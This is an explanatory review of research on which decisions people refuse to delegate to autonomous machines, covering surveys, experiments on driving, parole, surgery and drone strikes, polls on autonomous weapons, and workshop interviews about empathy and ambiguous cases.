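# Which Decisions People Refuse to Delegate to Autonomous Machines

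## What it means to refuse a machine a decision, and how refusal is measured

Psychologists, computer scientists, law professors and polling firms have studied which decisions people will hand over to a program, robot or AI agent, and which they want to keep in human hands. Delegation means letting a machine make a decision and act on it, and the machine is autonomous if it does so without a person approving each step. The studies word their questions differently, so anyone comparing two percentages needs to know what each group of respondents was asked.

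*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) begins with an invented user named Maya. Her AI agent has rebooked her flight to her sister's wedding at a lower fare, and she approves with a tap. When the agent offers to reschedule her blood-pressure medicine based on the night's readings, she hesitates. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 62.9% said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines.

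### Advice, human review and outright delegation

Maya's hesitation could mean several things. She might welcome advice, such as the agent noticing that her readings ran high and suggesting a call to her doctor. With advice, a person decides, and the machine's output is one of the things they consider. She might accept human review, in which the agent produces a complete new schedule and her doctor checks it and makes the final decision. Or she might accept outright delegation, letting the agent change the schedule and tell her afterwards. Many people who would refuse outright delegation would accept advice.

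Refusing a machine a decision can mean giving it no part in the decision, or only denying it the power to decide alone. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray gave 100 people the case of a boy facing a risky operation, which could save him from paralysis or kill him. Participants chose whether the decision should be made by a computer system called HealthComp, by a Dr. Jones, or by Dr. Jones after hearing HealthComp's recommendation. Four people chose the machine, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with the recommendation. So 32% refused the machine any part in the decision, and 96% refused to let it decide alone. Either figure is a fair measure of refusal. Bigman and Gray offered no option in which HealthComp decides and the doctor signs off, so their results don't show whether people would accept a machine's decision with human review.

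Review is also harder to distinguish from outright delegation in practice than by definition. A doctor who signs forty machine-made schedules in a morning without changing any of them is reviewing in name only. Similarly, Maya approved the flight booking with a tap, but it is not clear that she checked anything.

### Grounds for refusing

Four grounds for refusal recur across the studies, and the most familiar is the desire for empathy. Explaining a cancer patient's remaining treatment options takes medical knowledge, but many people also want the explanation to come from someone who can feel for the patient.

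Ambiguity covers cases with no clear rule, such as whether a bank should lend to an applicant who narrowly misses the income threshold because she spent half the year in hospital. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes workshops in four countries where participants saw AI as good at mechanical tasks, rigid about criteria, and largely unable to make subjective or morally complex judgements. The applicant would be hoping for what the paper calls "negotiability", the room to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system.

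Risk to life, as in the boy's operation, needs less explaining. Loss of control is a different worry, because it can arise even when nothing terrible is at stake and the machine is good at the job. An agent that negotiates someone's pay with her manager might do it well, and she might still want to be able to stop it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) states in its subtitle that people will use algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly.

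A person can have several of these four grounds for refusing a single decision. Maya's medicine involves both a risk to her health and a loss of say over her own body, and if she only answers "no" on a survey, researchers can't tell which led her to refuse. People may also have reasons outside the four grounds. Wheeler and colleagues showed reluctant respondents a list of reasons that included serious mistakes, human oversight and empathy, but also worries about personal data and enjoyment of the task.

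### Four terms from the research

Mind perception is how much of a mind people think something has. Psychologists divide it into agency, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience, the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain. Bigman and Gray proposed that people object to machines making moral decisions partly because they see too little agency and experience in machines. Objections based on empathy fit most naturally with a perceived lack of experience, while those based on ambiguity look closer to a perceived lack of agency, since they concern what the machine can understand.

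Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that participants lost confidence in a statistical forecaster after seeing it err, even when they had also seen it beat a human. Refusing a machine that performs worse than a doctor is sensible and does not count as algorithm aversion. Most survey questions do not tell respondents how well the machine performs, so a refusal in a survey is not necessarily evidence of aversion.

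Performance-based objections to a machine disappear if it becomes good and cheap enough, while principle-based objections remain however well it performs. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises a survey that Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School designed to distinguish the two. Participants rated occupations twice, first with today's AI and then with an imagined AI that outdoes humans at the job and costs less. Someone who objects to an AI data-entry clerk only in the first round is objecting to its performance, but if they object to an AI priest in both rounds, better engineering probably will not change their mind.

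This inference can be wrong, because a respondent who cannot believe that a machine would ever make a better therapist may still answer "no" in the second round out of doubt about its performance, and so appear to object on principle. Friis and Riley partly address this with a separate scale for moral repugnance, the sense that using AI in a given role is wrong whatever its benefits.

### Question formats

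Bigman and Gray asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, whether it was "appropriate" for a given decider to make the decision, whether that decider "should be the one" to make it, and whether it "should be forbidden" from doing so. They combined the three answers into one rating of permissibility. The scale measures what people think society should allow, which can differ from what they would choose for themselves. For example, a person can decline an AI surgeon without wanting a law against it. The scale also yields averages instead of percentages. Bigman and Gray define aversion as rating a machine's moral decisions less acceptable than a human's, so people can be averse to a machine they would, on balance, permit.

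A scale running from "human only" to "AI only" comes closer to the three acts described above. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, gave respondents four choices:

- no AI assistance, with the person doing the task alone;
- the human leads and the AI offers help when appropriate;
- the AI leads and asks for suggestions or confirmation when appropriate;
- full automation, with no human involvement once someone has assigned the task.

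The two middle steps correspond only roughly to advice and human review. An AI that asks for confirmation "when appropriate" might not ask at all, whereas under human review a person always makes the final decision. In the personal version of Lubars and Tan's survey, respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and in the expert version they imagined asking a qualified person to do it. The distinction matters for tasks such as diagnosing cancer, where few respondents could sensibly compare the AI with their own efforts.

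Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that an AI system could do the whole task, then asked, "how much of the task would you want it to do?" The options were "None", "A little", "A moderate amount", "A lot" and "The entire amount". Assuming the system is capable should remove some performance-based objections before respondents answer. But the answers measure only the share of the work people would hand over and don't show who would have the authority. Someone who answers "A lot" might want the agent to draft everything and send nothing, or might be happy to let it act unsupervised on most of the job.

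Survey items about comfort and trust are short and easy to answer, which makes them hard to interpret. Verasight asked for which tasks people would "only trust a human healthcare provider versus an AI agent". That question has no answer for a respondent who would like the AI to propose a dose and the doctor to approve it. Comfort is an even looser measure of refusal, because people accept many arrangements that make them uneasy.

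Wording of this kind can affect results even within one survey. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), 60% of US adults said they felt uncomfortable with AI in healthcare tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% said they felt comfortable. The same respondents also answered questions about particular tasks, with options that included AI working on its own and AI working with human review. They were generally open to AI doing both administrative and medical tasks if a human reviewed its work. The two questions did not cover identical tasks, so the contrast is not a controlled test of wording. Still, a reader who saw only the comfort question would think that most Americans want AI kept out of clinical care.

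In open interviews and workshops, people explain in their own words what they would hand over and on what conditions, and the researcher then sorts the explanations into themes. Some projects combine fixed and open answers. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) had workers score how much they wanted their own tasks automated and also recorded spoken answers about their concerns.

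### The same hundred people under three wordings

In this invented example, 100 patients hold settled views about who should set the dose of their blood-pressure medicine. Fifteen want no AI involved. Twenty-five would let their doctor take advice from an AI but want the doctor to work out the dose. Fifty would let the AI work out the dose if the doctor checked and approved it. Ten would let the AI set the dose alone. Anyone who accepts a larger role for the AI also accepts the smaller ones.

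| Invented question | Yes | No | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you accept AI having any part in setting your dose? | 85 | 15 | 15% |
| Would you let AI work out your dose if your doctor had to approve it? | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Would you let AI set your dose on its own? | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Each patient's view is the same in every row. The 25 who accept only advice switch from "yes" to "no" at the second question, and the 50 who insist on approval switch at the third. A newspaper could accurately report that 85% of patients accept AI in prescribing or that 90% reject it, depending on which question it cited.

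The unit a study counts can also mislead. Shao and colleagues report the share of *tasks* that workers on average would like to automate, and Friis and Riley report the share of *occupations* in which the public supports automation. Neither figure can be compared directly with Verasight's 62.9%, which is a share of people.

### What each method can show

To learn how common a view is in a country, researchers need a sample that resembles its population. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from its American Trends Panel, which Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, describes as a nationally representative panel of randomly selected adults. Random selection matters because people who volunteer for surveys about technology may differ from those who do not. Friis and Riley instead used quotas to match their 2,357 participants to census demographics, according to the abstract reproduced in *Are some applications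 of AI repugnant?* (2026), but quotas correct only for the traits they include. The abstract reports 23,570 occupation ratings, which is ten per participant and about 25 for each of the 940 occupations.

Online panels are cheaper and let researchers cover many tasks, but they are better for comparing tasks than for estimating how many people in the country would refuse. Lubars and Tan recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Of their 992 usable respondents, 557 were 35 or younger and only 14 were over 65, and each task in each version of the survey got only four or five answers. Wheeler and colleagues had 289 respondents, all with prior experience of AI, and 61.9% of them felt positive about it. The refusal rate in such a group is probably lower than in the wider public.

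Woodruff and colleagues ran workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A workshop can turn up reasons for refusal that no pollster had thought to put on a checklist, but 60 people are too few to establish what share of Finns, for example, would refuse to delegate a given decision.

Only a randomized experiment gives direct evidence of what causes a refusal. Bigman and Gray randomly told participants that either a human or a machine would make a decision. If the two groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the type of decider caused the difference.

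The law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch varied more factors at once in a study they describe in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* About 4,000 people each read one of four scenarios, with stakes ranging from a coffee-shop gift card to a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. The survey software randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the initial decider, gave details such as cost, speed and accuracy, and offered the chance to switch. Of those who started with the algorithm, 62% kept it, while 42% of those who started with the human switched to the algorithm, a difference of about 20 percentage points due to the random starting point alone.

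Their result on accuracy is relevant to every survey that does not specify how well the human and the machine perform. When respondents had no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human; when they learned that both deciders were equally accurate, they split almost evenly. Much of the preference for humans in these everyday cases therefore seems to have come from a guess that the algorithm would make more mistakes. The same may not hold for surgery or an air strike. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so the answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose. Wheeler and colleagues caution that such preferences may change once people live with a working agent and its errors.

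## Life-and-death decisions: experiments on driving, parole, medicine and war

When Bambauer and Risch told people that a human and an algorithm were equally accurate at deciding everyday matters such as a traffic fine, about half chose the algorithm. Bigman and Gray offered a similar choice about the boy facing a risky operation. The doctor and the computer system both had a 75% success rate, and 7% of participants chose the computer. The studies differ in more than their stakes, but the contrast suggests that people are much less willing to choose a machine that performs as well as a human when a child may die.

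That choice came near the end of a series of online experiments with participants from the United States and Canada, recruited through Mechanical Turk. In most of them, each participant read about one decider, human or machine, and rated its permissibility from 1 to 5. These were the average ratings, with participant numbers before exclusions:

| Study | Decision and outcome | Participants | Machine | Human | Gap |
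|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving, no outcome given | 242 | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| 2 | Parole, no outcome given | 241 | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| 3 | Surgery, the boy dies | 240 | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Drone strike, four children die | 242 | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |
| 4, repeated | Same strike, no mention of compassion | 243 | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.12 |
| 5 | Drone strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 485 | 1.90 | 3.53 | 1.63 |
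| 6 | Surgery, the boy recovers | 239 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |

### Driving, and what an effect size means

In Study 1, everyone read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, which can affect people in the car, pedestrians and people in other cars. One group then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, while the other read that "an autonomous computer program" would make them in a new self-driving model.

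The gap of 1.53 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much individual ratings vary. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, divides the gap by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of ratings around their average. The standard deviation was 1.13 for the program and 0.74 for the human driver, which combine to about 0.955:

*d* = (4.33 − 2.80) ÷ 0.955 ≈ 1.60

By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random participant who had read about the human driver would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 87% of the time. That figure would be 50% with no effect and about 64% with a medium effect.

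On average, participants were close to neutral about the program, rating it 2.80 on a scale with a midpoint of 3, so much of the large *d* comes from how readily they accepted human drivers. Bigman and Gray did not ask whether participants would ride in such a car, which people may do without approving of it. The paper also has a small reporting error. Excluding the 23 of 242 participants who failed a comprehension question leaves 219, but the statistical test implies 240. The discrepancy hardly matters because the gap between the ratings for human drivers and the program is so wide.

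### Parole and perceived mind

In Study 2, participants read about parole decisions made either by CompNet, a government supercomputer, or by a state committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives. They all also read that parole depends on factors such as the convict's remorse and criminal history, and on the emotional testimony of victims. A supercomputer seems poorly suited to weighing remorse or emotional testimony, so this description may have favoured the committee.

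Before rating permissibility, participants rated the decider's mind on six questions about agency, including foresight and the ability to plan, and six about experience, including fear, guilt and compassion. CompNet scored 2.73 for agency, and the committee scored 3.88. For experience, CompNet scored 1.20, close to the lowest possible score, and the committee scored 3.70.

Bigman and Gray then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. Here the effect would run from the type of decider, through perceived mind, to permissibility. The analysis estimates how much less mind people see in the machine, and how closely perceived mind goes with permissibility once the type of decider is held constant. Multiplying those two numbers gives the indirect effect, and the remainder is the direct effect. The researchers coded the machine as 1 and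 the committee as −1, so their coefficients are half the size of the gap between the groups:

total effect (−0.80) = effect through agency and experience (−0.48) + direct effect (−0.32)

Perceived mind statistically accounts for about 60% of the aversion to machine parole. The direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero in both experiments on the failed drone strike and in both surgery experiments.

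The data fit the explanation, but they don't establish that people refuse a machine because they see little mind in it. The researchers randomly assigned the decider, not the participants' beliefs about its mind. Someone who recoils from computerised parole might rate the computer lower on everything, including its intelligence. This is a particular worry in Study 3, where participants rated permissibility before mind. A general distrust of computers could also lower both ratings. And since nearly everyone gave the machine a very low score for experience, "cannot feel" and "is a machine" are almost the same variable in these data and are hard to separate with any regression.

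A better test is to vary only the decision-maker's perceived mind. Bigman and Gray did this in a further experiment with 485 participants, using a human, Colonel Jones, who decides on a risky drone strike. Describing him as high in agency raised his permissibility rating from 2.71 to 3.27, and describing him as high in experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. So perceived mind affects whom people allow to make such decisions, at least among humans. Each change raised the rating by about half a point, while the gap between the colonel and the machine in Study 5 was 1.63.

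### When the machine's decision turns out well

A simpler explanation is that people expect machines to make worse decisions. Studies 1 and 2 could not rule this out, because participants never learned what the driver or the parole board decided. In Studies 3 to 6, participants read about a particular decision and its result.

In the surgery scenario, a boy named Jason faced an operation that had a 5% chance of killing him, and his parents could not be reached. Either HealthComp or Dr. Jones decided to operate, and Jason died. In the military scenario, a drone over Baghdad spotted a man hiding in a crowded suburb who matched the description of a known terrorist. Either CompNet or Colonel Jones decided to fire. The missile missed the terrorist and killed four children on their way to school.

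Both scenarios described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having a great capacity for it, which practically gave participants a reason to object. When Bigman and Gray repeated the drone experiment without these descriptions, the gap narrowed only from 1.28 to 1.12.

Study 5 added a version in which the missile kills the terrorist and only slightly injures a few bystanders. The better outcome raised ratings for both deciders, from an average of 2.37 to 3.08, but did not reliably shrink the colonel's advantage over the machine. Who made the decision mattered more than twice as much as whether the strike killed the terrorist or four children. In the Study 6 scenario, which did not mention anyone's compassion, Jason's operation succeeded and he regained control of his body. HealthComp still scored 0.72 lower than the doctor (*d* = 0.62).

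If people objected only because they expected worse results, the gap should have closed once they knew that the machine and the human had made the same decision with the same good result. Even after saving Jason, HealthComp scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.81 that Dr. Jones received in Study 3 after Jason died. That comparison is rough because the two experiments used different wording.

Still, a single success is little evidence of how often a decider succeeds. A participant could reasonably think that HealthComp got lucky with Jason and should not make such decisions in future. Studies 5 and 6 count against the idea that people were reacting to a bad result in that case, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that people doubt the machine's reliability. To test that second idea, researchers need to tell participants the machine's track record.

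### Advice, a feeling voice and a better record

Bigman and Gray used the surgery scenario to test three ways of making the machine more acceptable. Limiting it to advice had the clearest appeal, since most people chose a doctor advised by HealthComp. But this leaves the decision to the doctor, so it shows that people value the machine's input and doesn't make them comfortable with the machine deciding.

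People were not significantly more accepting of a machine that claimed to have feelings. In Study 8, 240 people listened to a recording of HealthComp. Some heard an expressionless computer voice that said it had no emotions, while others heard an expressive voice that said it could feel. Permissibility was rated 2.29 with the flat voice and 2.43 with the expressive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may seem both more acceptable and more unnerving, and that these reactions cancel out. The expressive voice was also not very convincing. It raised HealthComp's rating for experience only from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would treat a machine they really believed could feel.

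Greater expertise made people much more willing to choose a machine in Study 9, where 201 people chose between HealthComp and Dr. Jones after reading both success rates. When both rates were 75%, 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% did. For most participants, then, the objection was about performance. The other 28% either did not believe the figures or preferred a doctor who would fail 20 more patients in every hundred.

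In a second version of Study 9, each of the 482 participants read about only one decider, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. All also read that doctors average 75%. This time the better record had no detectable effect on permissibility. HealthComp at 95% scored 2.63 and Dr. Jones at 75% scored 2.94, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Participants made a choice in one version and gave a rating in the other, so the side-by-side comparison may not fully explain the difference in results, though it probably matters a great deal. Researchers who ask about a machine surgeon on its own may find much more resistance than a hospital would if it showed patients both success rates and asked them to choose.

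### Objections to weighing harms by consequences

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, propose a rival explanation, that people object to how they think algorithms decide. People assume that algorithms use *maximisation*, which means choosing whatever option scores best on some predefined outcome and ignoring everything else. This is fine for finding the fastest route home but less welcome when an insurer decides whether to pay for a customer's medicine, because many people think some things are wrong even if they produce a better total outcome. Moral philosophers call the view that only outcomes matter consequentialism, and on this explanation people refuse algorithms because they take them to be consequentialists.

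Most of the evidence comes from experiments about a fictional health insurer. In one experiment, 707 people rated how likely a human employee and an algorithm were to make one of seven decisions by maximising, for example by weighing only measurable costs and benefits. They rated the algorithm 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, with little variation across decisions.

In another study, 706 people imagined being customers of an insurer and rated how likely they were to leave if it gave one of seven decisions to an algorithm. On a scale from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch), the average was 1.81 for choosing who receives advertisements and 3.38 for deciding whether to cover a prescribed medicine. Across the seven decisions, the intention to leave was strongly correlated (0.93) with how far people saw the decision as a matter of right and wrong. It was also higher for decisions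 where people thought maximising was less acceptable.

This fills a gap in the earlier work. Bigman and Gray studied only moral dilemmas, and acknowledged that people might also be averse to machines making non-moral decisions. Dietvorst and Bartels did not manage to vary a decision's moral weight while keeping everything else constant. In one of their studies, however, moral conviction predicted a preference for humans even after they controlled for how important people thought the decision was.

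To separate the two explanations, researchers need a human who maximises. A human employee has a full mind, so if people objected to machines only because they lack one, it should make little difference how the employee is trained. Dietvorst and Bartels tested this with 1,605 people and the medicine decision. Some participants read that the new decider would be trained to weigh "only" measurable costs and benefits, and others read nothing about training. These were the average intentions to leave the insurer, leaving out participants who failed a comprehension check:

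| Decider | No training mentioned | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training the human to maximise raised the intention to leave by 0.56, while training the algorithm raised it by only 0.17, as expected if people already assumed that algorithms maximise. The gap between human and algorithm fell from 0.81 to 0.42, so beliefs about maximising explain about half of the resistance to the algorithm in this one case. The rest could come from the algorithm's lack of a mind, or from people's hope that a trained employee would still bend the rules for a sick customer.

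The experiment does not cleanly separate the explanations, though. An employee ordered to consider only measurable costs and benefits may also seem colder, much like the low-experience version of Colonel Jones. If so, perceived mind accounts for part of the 0.56. Bigman and Gray's Study 9 is also a problem for the maximising account, since 72% of participants reasoned from consequences themselves and handed a child's operation to a machine because it had the better results. One possible reply is that the surgery involves only one patient, who bears both the risks and the benefits, whereas an insurer weighs a customer's health against money.

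An experiment with 625 usable British participants bears on both explanations. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, had people judge the actions of "Alice", who was either a human or a machine. In one of nine scenarios, she swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was, and the researchers estimated how wrongness depended on the other two ratings, on scales running from 0 to 1:

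- for a human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention
- for a machine: wrongness = 0.199 + 0.334 × harm + 0.216 × intention + 0.158 × harm × intention

In a pure accident, where intention is zero, harm has a weight of 0.334 for a machine and 0.204 for a human. People therefore judged the machine more by results and the human more by intentions. When the machine was described as having more agency, such as the ability to plan, people judged it more as they judged the human, and the difference between the two formulas shrank by more than half. Describing the machine as able to feel had no robust effect.

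That result supports the agency half of the mind-perception explanation but not the experience half. It also suggests that the two explanations are connected, since how much agency people see in a machine affects whether they judge it by outcomes. But Zhang and colleagues measured blame for what Alice had done, and someone can blame a machine as they would a person and still not want it to decide.

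Myers and Everett extended the maximising account to advice in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being. In four studies with 2,604 participants, people expected AI moral advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, and they distrusted utilitarian advisers. If that is right, leaving the final decision to a person will not remove every objection, because people may also doubt the AI's advice.

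Dietvorst and Bartels do not offer a way to make algorithms acceptable for moral trade-offs. An engineer could forbid an algorithm from breaking certain moral rules, but people disagree about the rules and, as Dietvorst told Chicago Booth, his business school's magazine, "have a ton of moral rules that often conflict." He advised organisations to consider giving a human the final say when a decision clearly has a moral impact.

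### Enforcing rules that people have already made

Some moral work consists of checking that a settled rule is followed, without weighing harms. For example, a clothing company that has promised not to buy from factories using forced labour needs someone to check the factories. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) call this role moral compliance in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* and found that people often view AI favourably in it.

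In their first study, 259 people read about a company that wanted to make athletic shoes ethically. Either an AI called Evalu8 or one of its executives was responsible for compliance. Intentions to buy the shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive, a small effect (*d* = 0.26). A second study with 396 Australian students found a similar advantage for AI with both milk and T-shirts. In a third study, about a bank, participants judged the AI's role more appropriate and were more willing to bank there, with a combined score of 5.24 against 4.21.

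Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to perceived motives. Participants in the bank study saw fewer ulterior motives in the AI (3.02 out of 7) than in the executive (4.36). The researchers then tested this more directly by telling some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. If the AI's advantage depended on seeming disinterested, this news should have removed it. The news lowered intentions to buy for both, but the AI kept about the same small lead. Participants still saw more self-interest in the executive, however, so the test did not equalize perceived motives and leaves the explanation unproven.

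It also matters that these studies compared the AI with people who had a financial reason to cheat, since the company's profits affected executives' pay. And an intention to buy shoes is an indirect measure of whom people want in charge.

In their fifth study, Nyilasy and colleagues asked 302 people to compare an AI directly with a human named Everett and say which would produce more ethical outcomes, on a slider from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce labour standards the company had already adopted, and 34.5 when the job was to decide what those standards should be. Given the number of participants and the wide spread of answers, 46.9 can't be distinguished from an even split, while 34.5 is a clear preference for the human.

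The two groups also gave different reasons. In the enforcement group, 35% mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the standard-setting group. Of that second group, 52% said moral matters need a human because they are emotional, subjective or complex.

Both earlier explanations fit this pattern. Applying a fixed rule seems to need less of a mind than making a rule, and it does not require trading one harm against another. The findings may not extend to life-and-death decisions, though. A rule against firing on civilians is harder to apply than a rule against forced labour, because a weapon must first identify civilians.

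### How far the 2018 results still hold

Bigman and Gray published their experiments in 2018, years before ChatGPT. Their participants imagined an "autonomous statistics-based computer system", and in the surgery experiments they rated HealthComp's agency between 2.31 and 2.51 out of 5. Someone who has since talked through a diagnosis with a chatbot might rate it higher. If so, and if people are averse to machines making these decisions because they perceive too little mind in them, the aversion should have weakened since 2018.

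No direct replication from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, so this remains a guess. The closest recent evidence is the 34.5 that Nyilasy and colleagues found when the job was to set moral standards. It suggests that people still prefer a human for open moral decisions, but it comes from a different question about a much less frightening subject, so it can't show whether the 2018 gaps have grown or shrunk.

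### Public opinion on autonomous weapons

War is the only setting in this section on which pollsters have asked people in many countries similar questions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that people commonly describe autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) polled 20,505 adults in 28 countries and found that an average of 61% opposed using these weapons in war, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion.

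Two years earlier, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) had also reported 61% opposition, up from 56% in January 2017. Opposition was strongest in Turkey, at 78%, while half of Indian respondents were in favour.

Opponents of the weapons commissioned these polls. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the 2020–21 survey. According to the wording published by Human Rights Watch (2021), respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons, and that today's drones are different because humans select and attack the targets. That description is fair, but it draws respondents' attention to the absence of a human just before they give their opinion. The samples also represented the general population in only 18 of the 28 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots survey shows opposition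 remains strong* (2021).

In the 2018 poll, 66% of opponents were concerned that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill" (Amnesty International, 2019), and 54% were concerned that they would be unaccountable. The first objection is one of principle, since a more accurate weapon would still be a machine that kills.

More recent polling shows milder opposition. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

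The fully autonomous lethal system received the least support in every country. Support fell as the AI took over more of the decision, and removing the human reduced support more when the system could kill. The fully autonomous lethal system averaged below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89), so people in the other eight countries did not, on average, reject it.

The two polls don't show that opposition has collapsed since 2021, because they covered different countries and used different scales. The new question also described a *defence* system attacking enemy units on a battlefield, with no mention of civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect that more people would have objected on principle to an offensive weapon. Bigman and Gray's drone program, which fired into a crowded suburb, scored below 2 out of 5 in all their drone experiments. People may be judging who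 is likely to die as well as whether a human or a machine decides.

The survey separately measured principled opposition by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. People who agreed were less likely to accept the autonomous lethal system, but their agreement barely predicted their support for the six uses taken together. Belief in the general benefits of AI was a much better predictor. Even for the autonomous lethal system, its association with support was about four times as strong as that of principled opposition. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. One explanation they suggest is that people who think AI is dangerous don't want to face an enemy that has it when their own army does not.

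## Empathy, intuition and ambiguous cases: what people say in interviews

When people explain a refusal in their own words, rather than respond to a pollster's statements about life and death, they often worry that a machine would miss something about the individual case. A job applicant might lack the right diploma but learn fast, or a tenant might have missed the rent because her child was in hospital.

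Woodruff and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or Ipsos, collected many such explanations at their workshops in November and December 2019. Their paper's title comes from a Finnish participant who worried that AI could become "a cold, technical decision-maker" in matters that should have a humane side.

### How the workshops ran

The researchers held two workshops in Germany and one in each of the other three countries, each with 12 people. Because these were group discussions, participants could influence one another, unlike people interviewed alone. Recruiters looked for a mix of ages, incomes, education levels and experience with AI. Each session lasted three hours, including about an hour of teaching on AI and machine learning. Participants then split into groups of six and discussed two of four scenarios: stroke diagnosis, screening job applicants, credit scoring, and facial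 recognition for the police.

Every scenario involved a choice between three AI systems, with accuracies of 75%, 85% and 95%. The most accurate system was always the least transparent. In the stroke scenario, for example, doctors would get all the reasons for a diagnosis from the 75% system and none from the 95% system. The researchers exaggerated some of these trade-offs to provoke discussion.

The moderators asked people to choose between machines, not between a machine and a person. Participants kept bringing up humans anyway, which suggests that the questions did not prompt their wish for a human. It is less clear where they got their picture of AI, because they had just had a lesson that covered rule-based systems. The researchers acknowledge that this lesson presumably influenced some of the qualities people mentioned.

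### Why an autopilot is acceptable and a hiring system is not

One German participant was happy to leave driving or flying to AI. These tasks are complex but technical, and as a passenger this person wanted the highest possible safety and did not need an explanation. Another German participant would trust a machine with simple tasks but would feel unsafe without knowing how it handled complex ones.

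On hiring, one participant said that a system can check whether an applicant has a degree or speaks a foreign language, but that judging whether someone fits "as a whole" takes a certain gut feeling. Another said that AI "has black or white" while life is everything in between. A Finnish participant, imagining being the applicant, thought it would be unfair to be assessed on knowledge alone and did not believe that AI could know what sort of people someone likes to work with.

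Together, these remarks amount to an argument:

1. AI applies fixed criteria, and a case either meets them or does not.
2. Some of what matters about an applicant, such as fitting into a team, is hard to write down as a criterion.
3. Someone therefore has to judge the whole person by gut feeling, and sometimes make an exception.
4. AI has no gut feeling, so that someone must be human.

The argument does not apply to autopilots because nearly everyone agrees on what a good flight is, and instruments can measure most of it. In hiring, the second step is hard to dispute, but the third is weaker because a manager's gut feeling about who fits in can also be a prejudice. The first and fourth steps are claims about technology, and they fit the systems of 2019 much better than they fit a chatbot that can ask an applicant follow-up questions.

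Within the same field, participants accepted machines for some decisions and wanted humans for others. One social housing worker would let a chatbot answer "How do I pay my rent?" but wanted a human for anyone who began, "I can't pay my rent because". In stroke diagnosis, some participants cared more about accuracy than explanation, but a group in Germany discussing hip replacements said that the decision depends on how much the patient is suffering, which they thought a computer could not judge. Others saw no need for a human judge when a camera had caught a car running a red light.

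Another German participant drew a different distinction, between questions people agree on and questions they don't. Everyone wants hospitals to save lives, so help from technology is welcome there. But people disagree about how much power the police should have, and this participant saw no point in bringing AI into a matter that humans had not settled. This explains some refusals better than AI's lack of gut feeling does. Even an AI with excellent intuition would have to take a side, and many people would object to a machine doing so.

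Some people also valued human inconsistency. Two Americans recalled that a credit-card company might give a caller one answer at eleven o'clock and another at one. A German participant feared that if every employer used the same AI, someone could send a thousand applications and get a thousand rejections.

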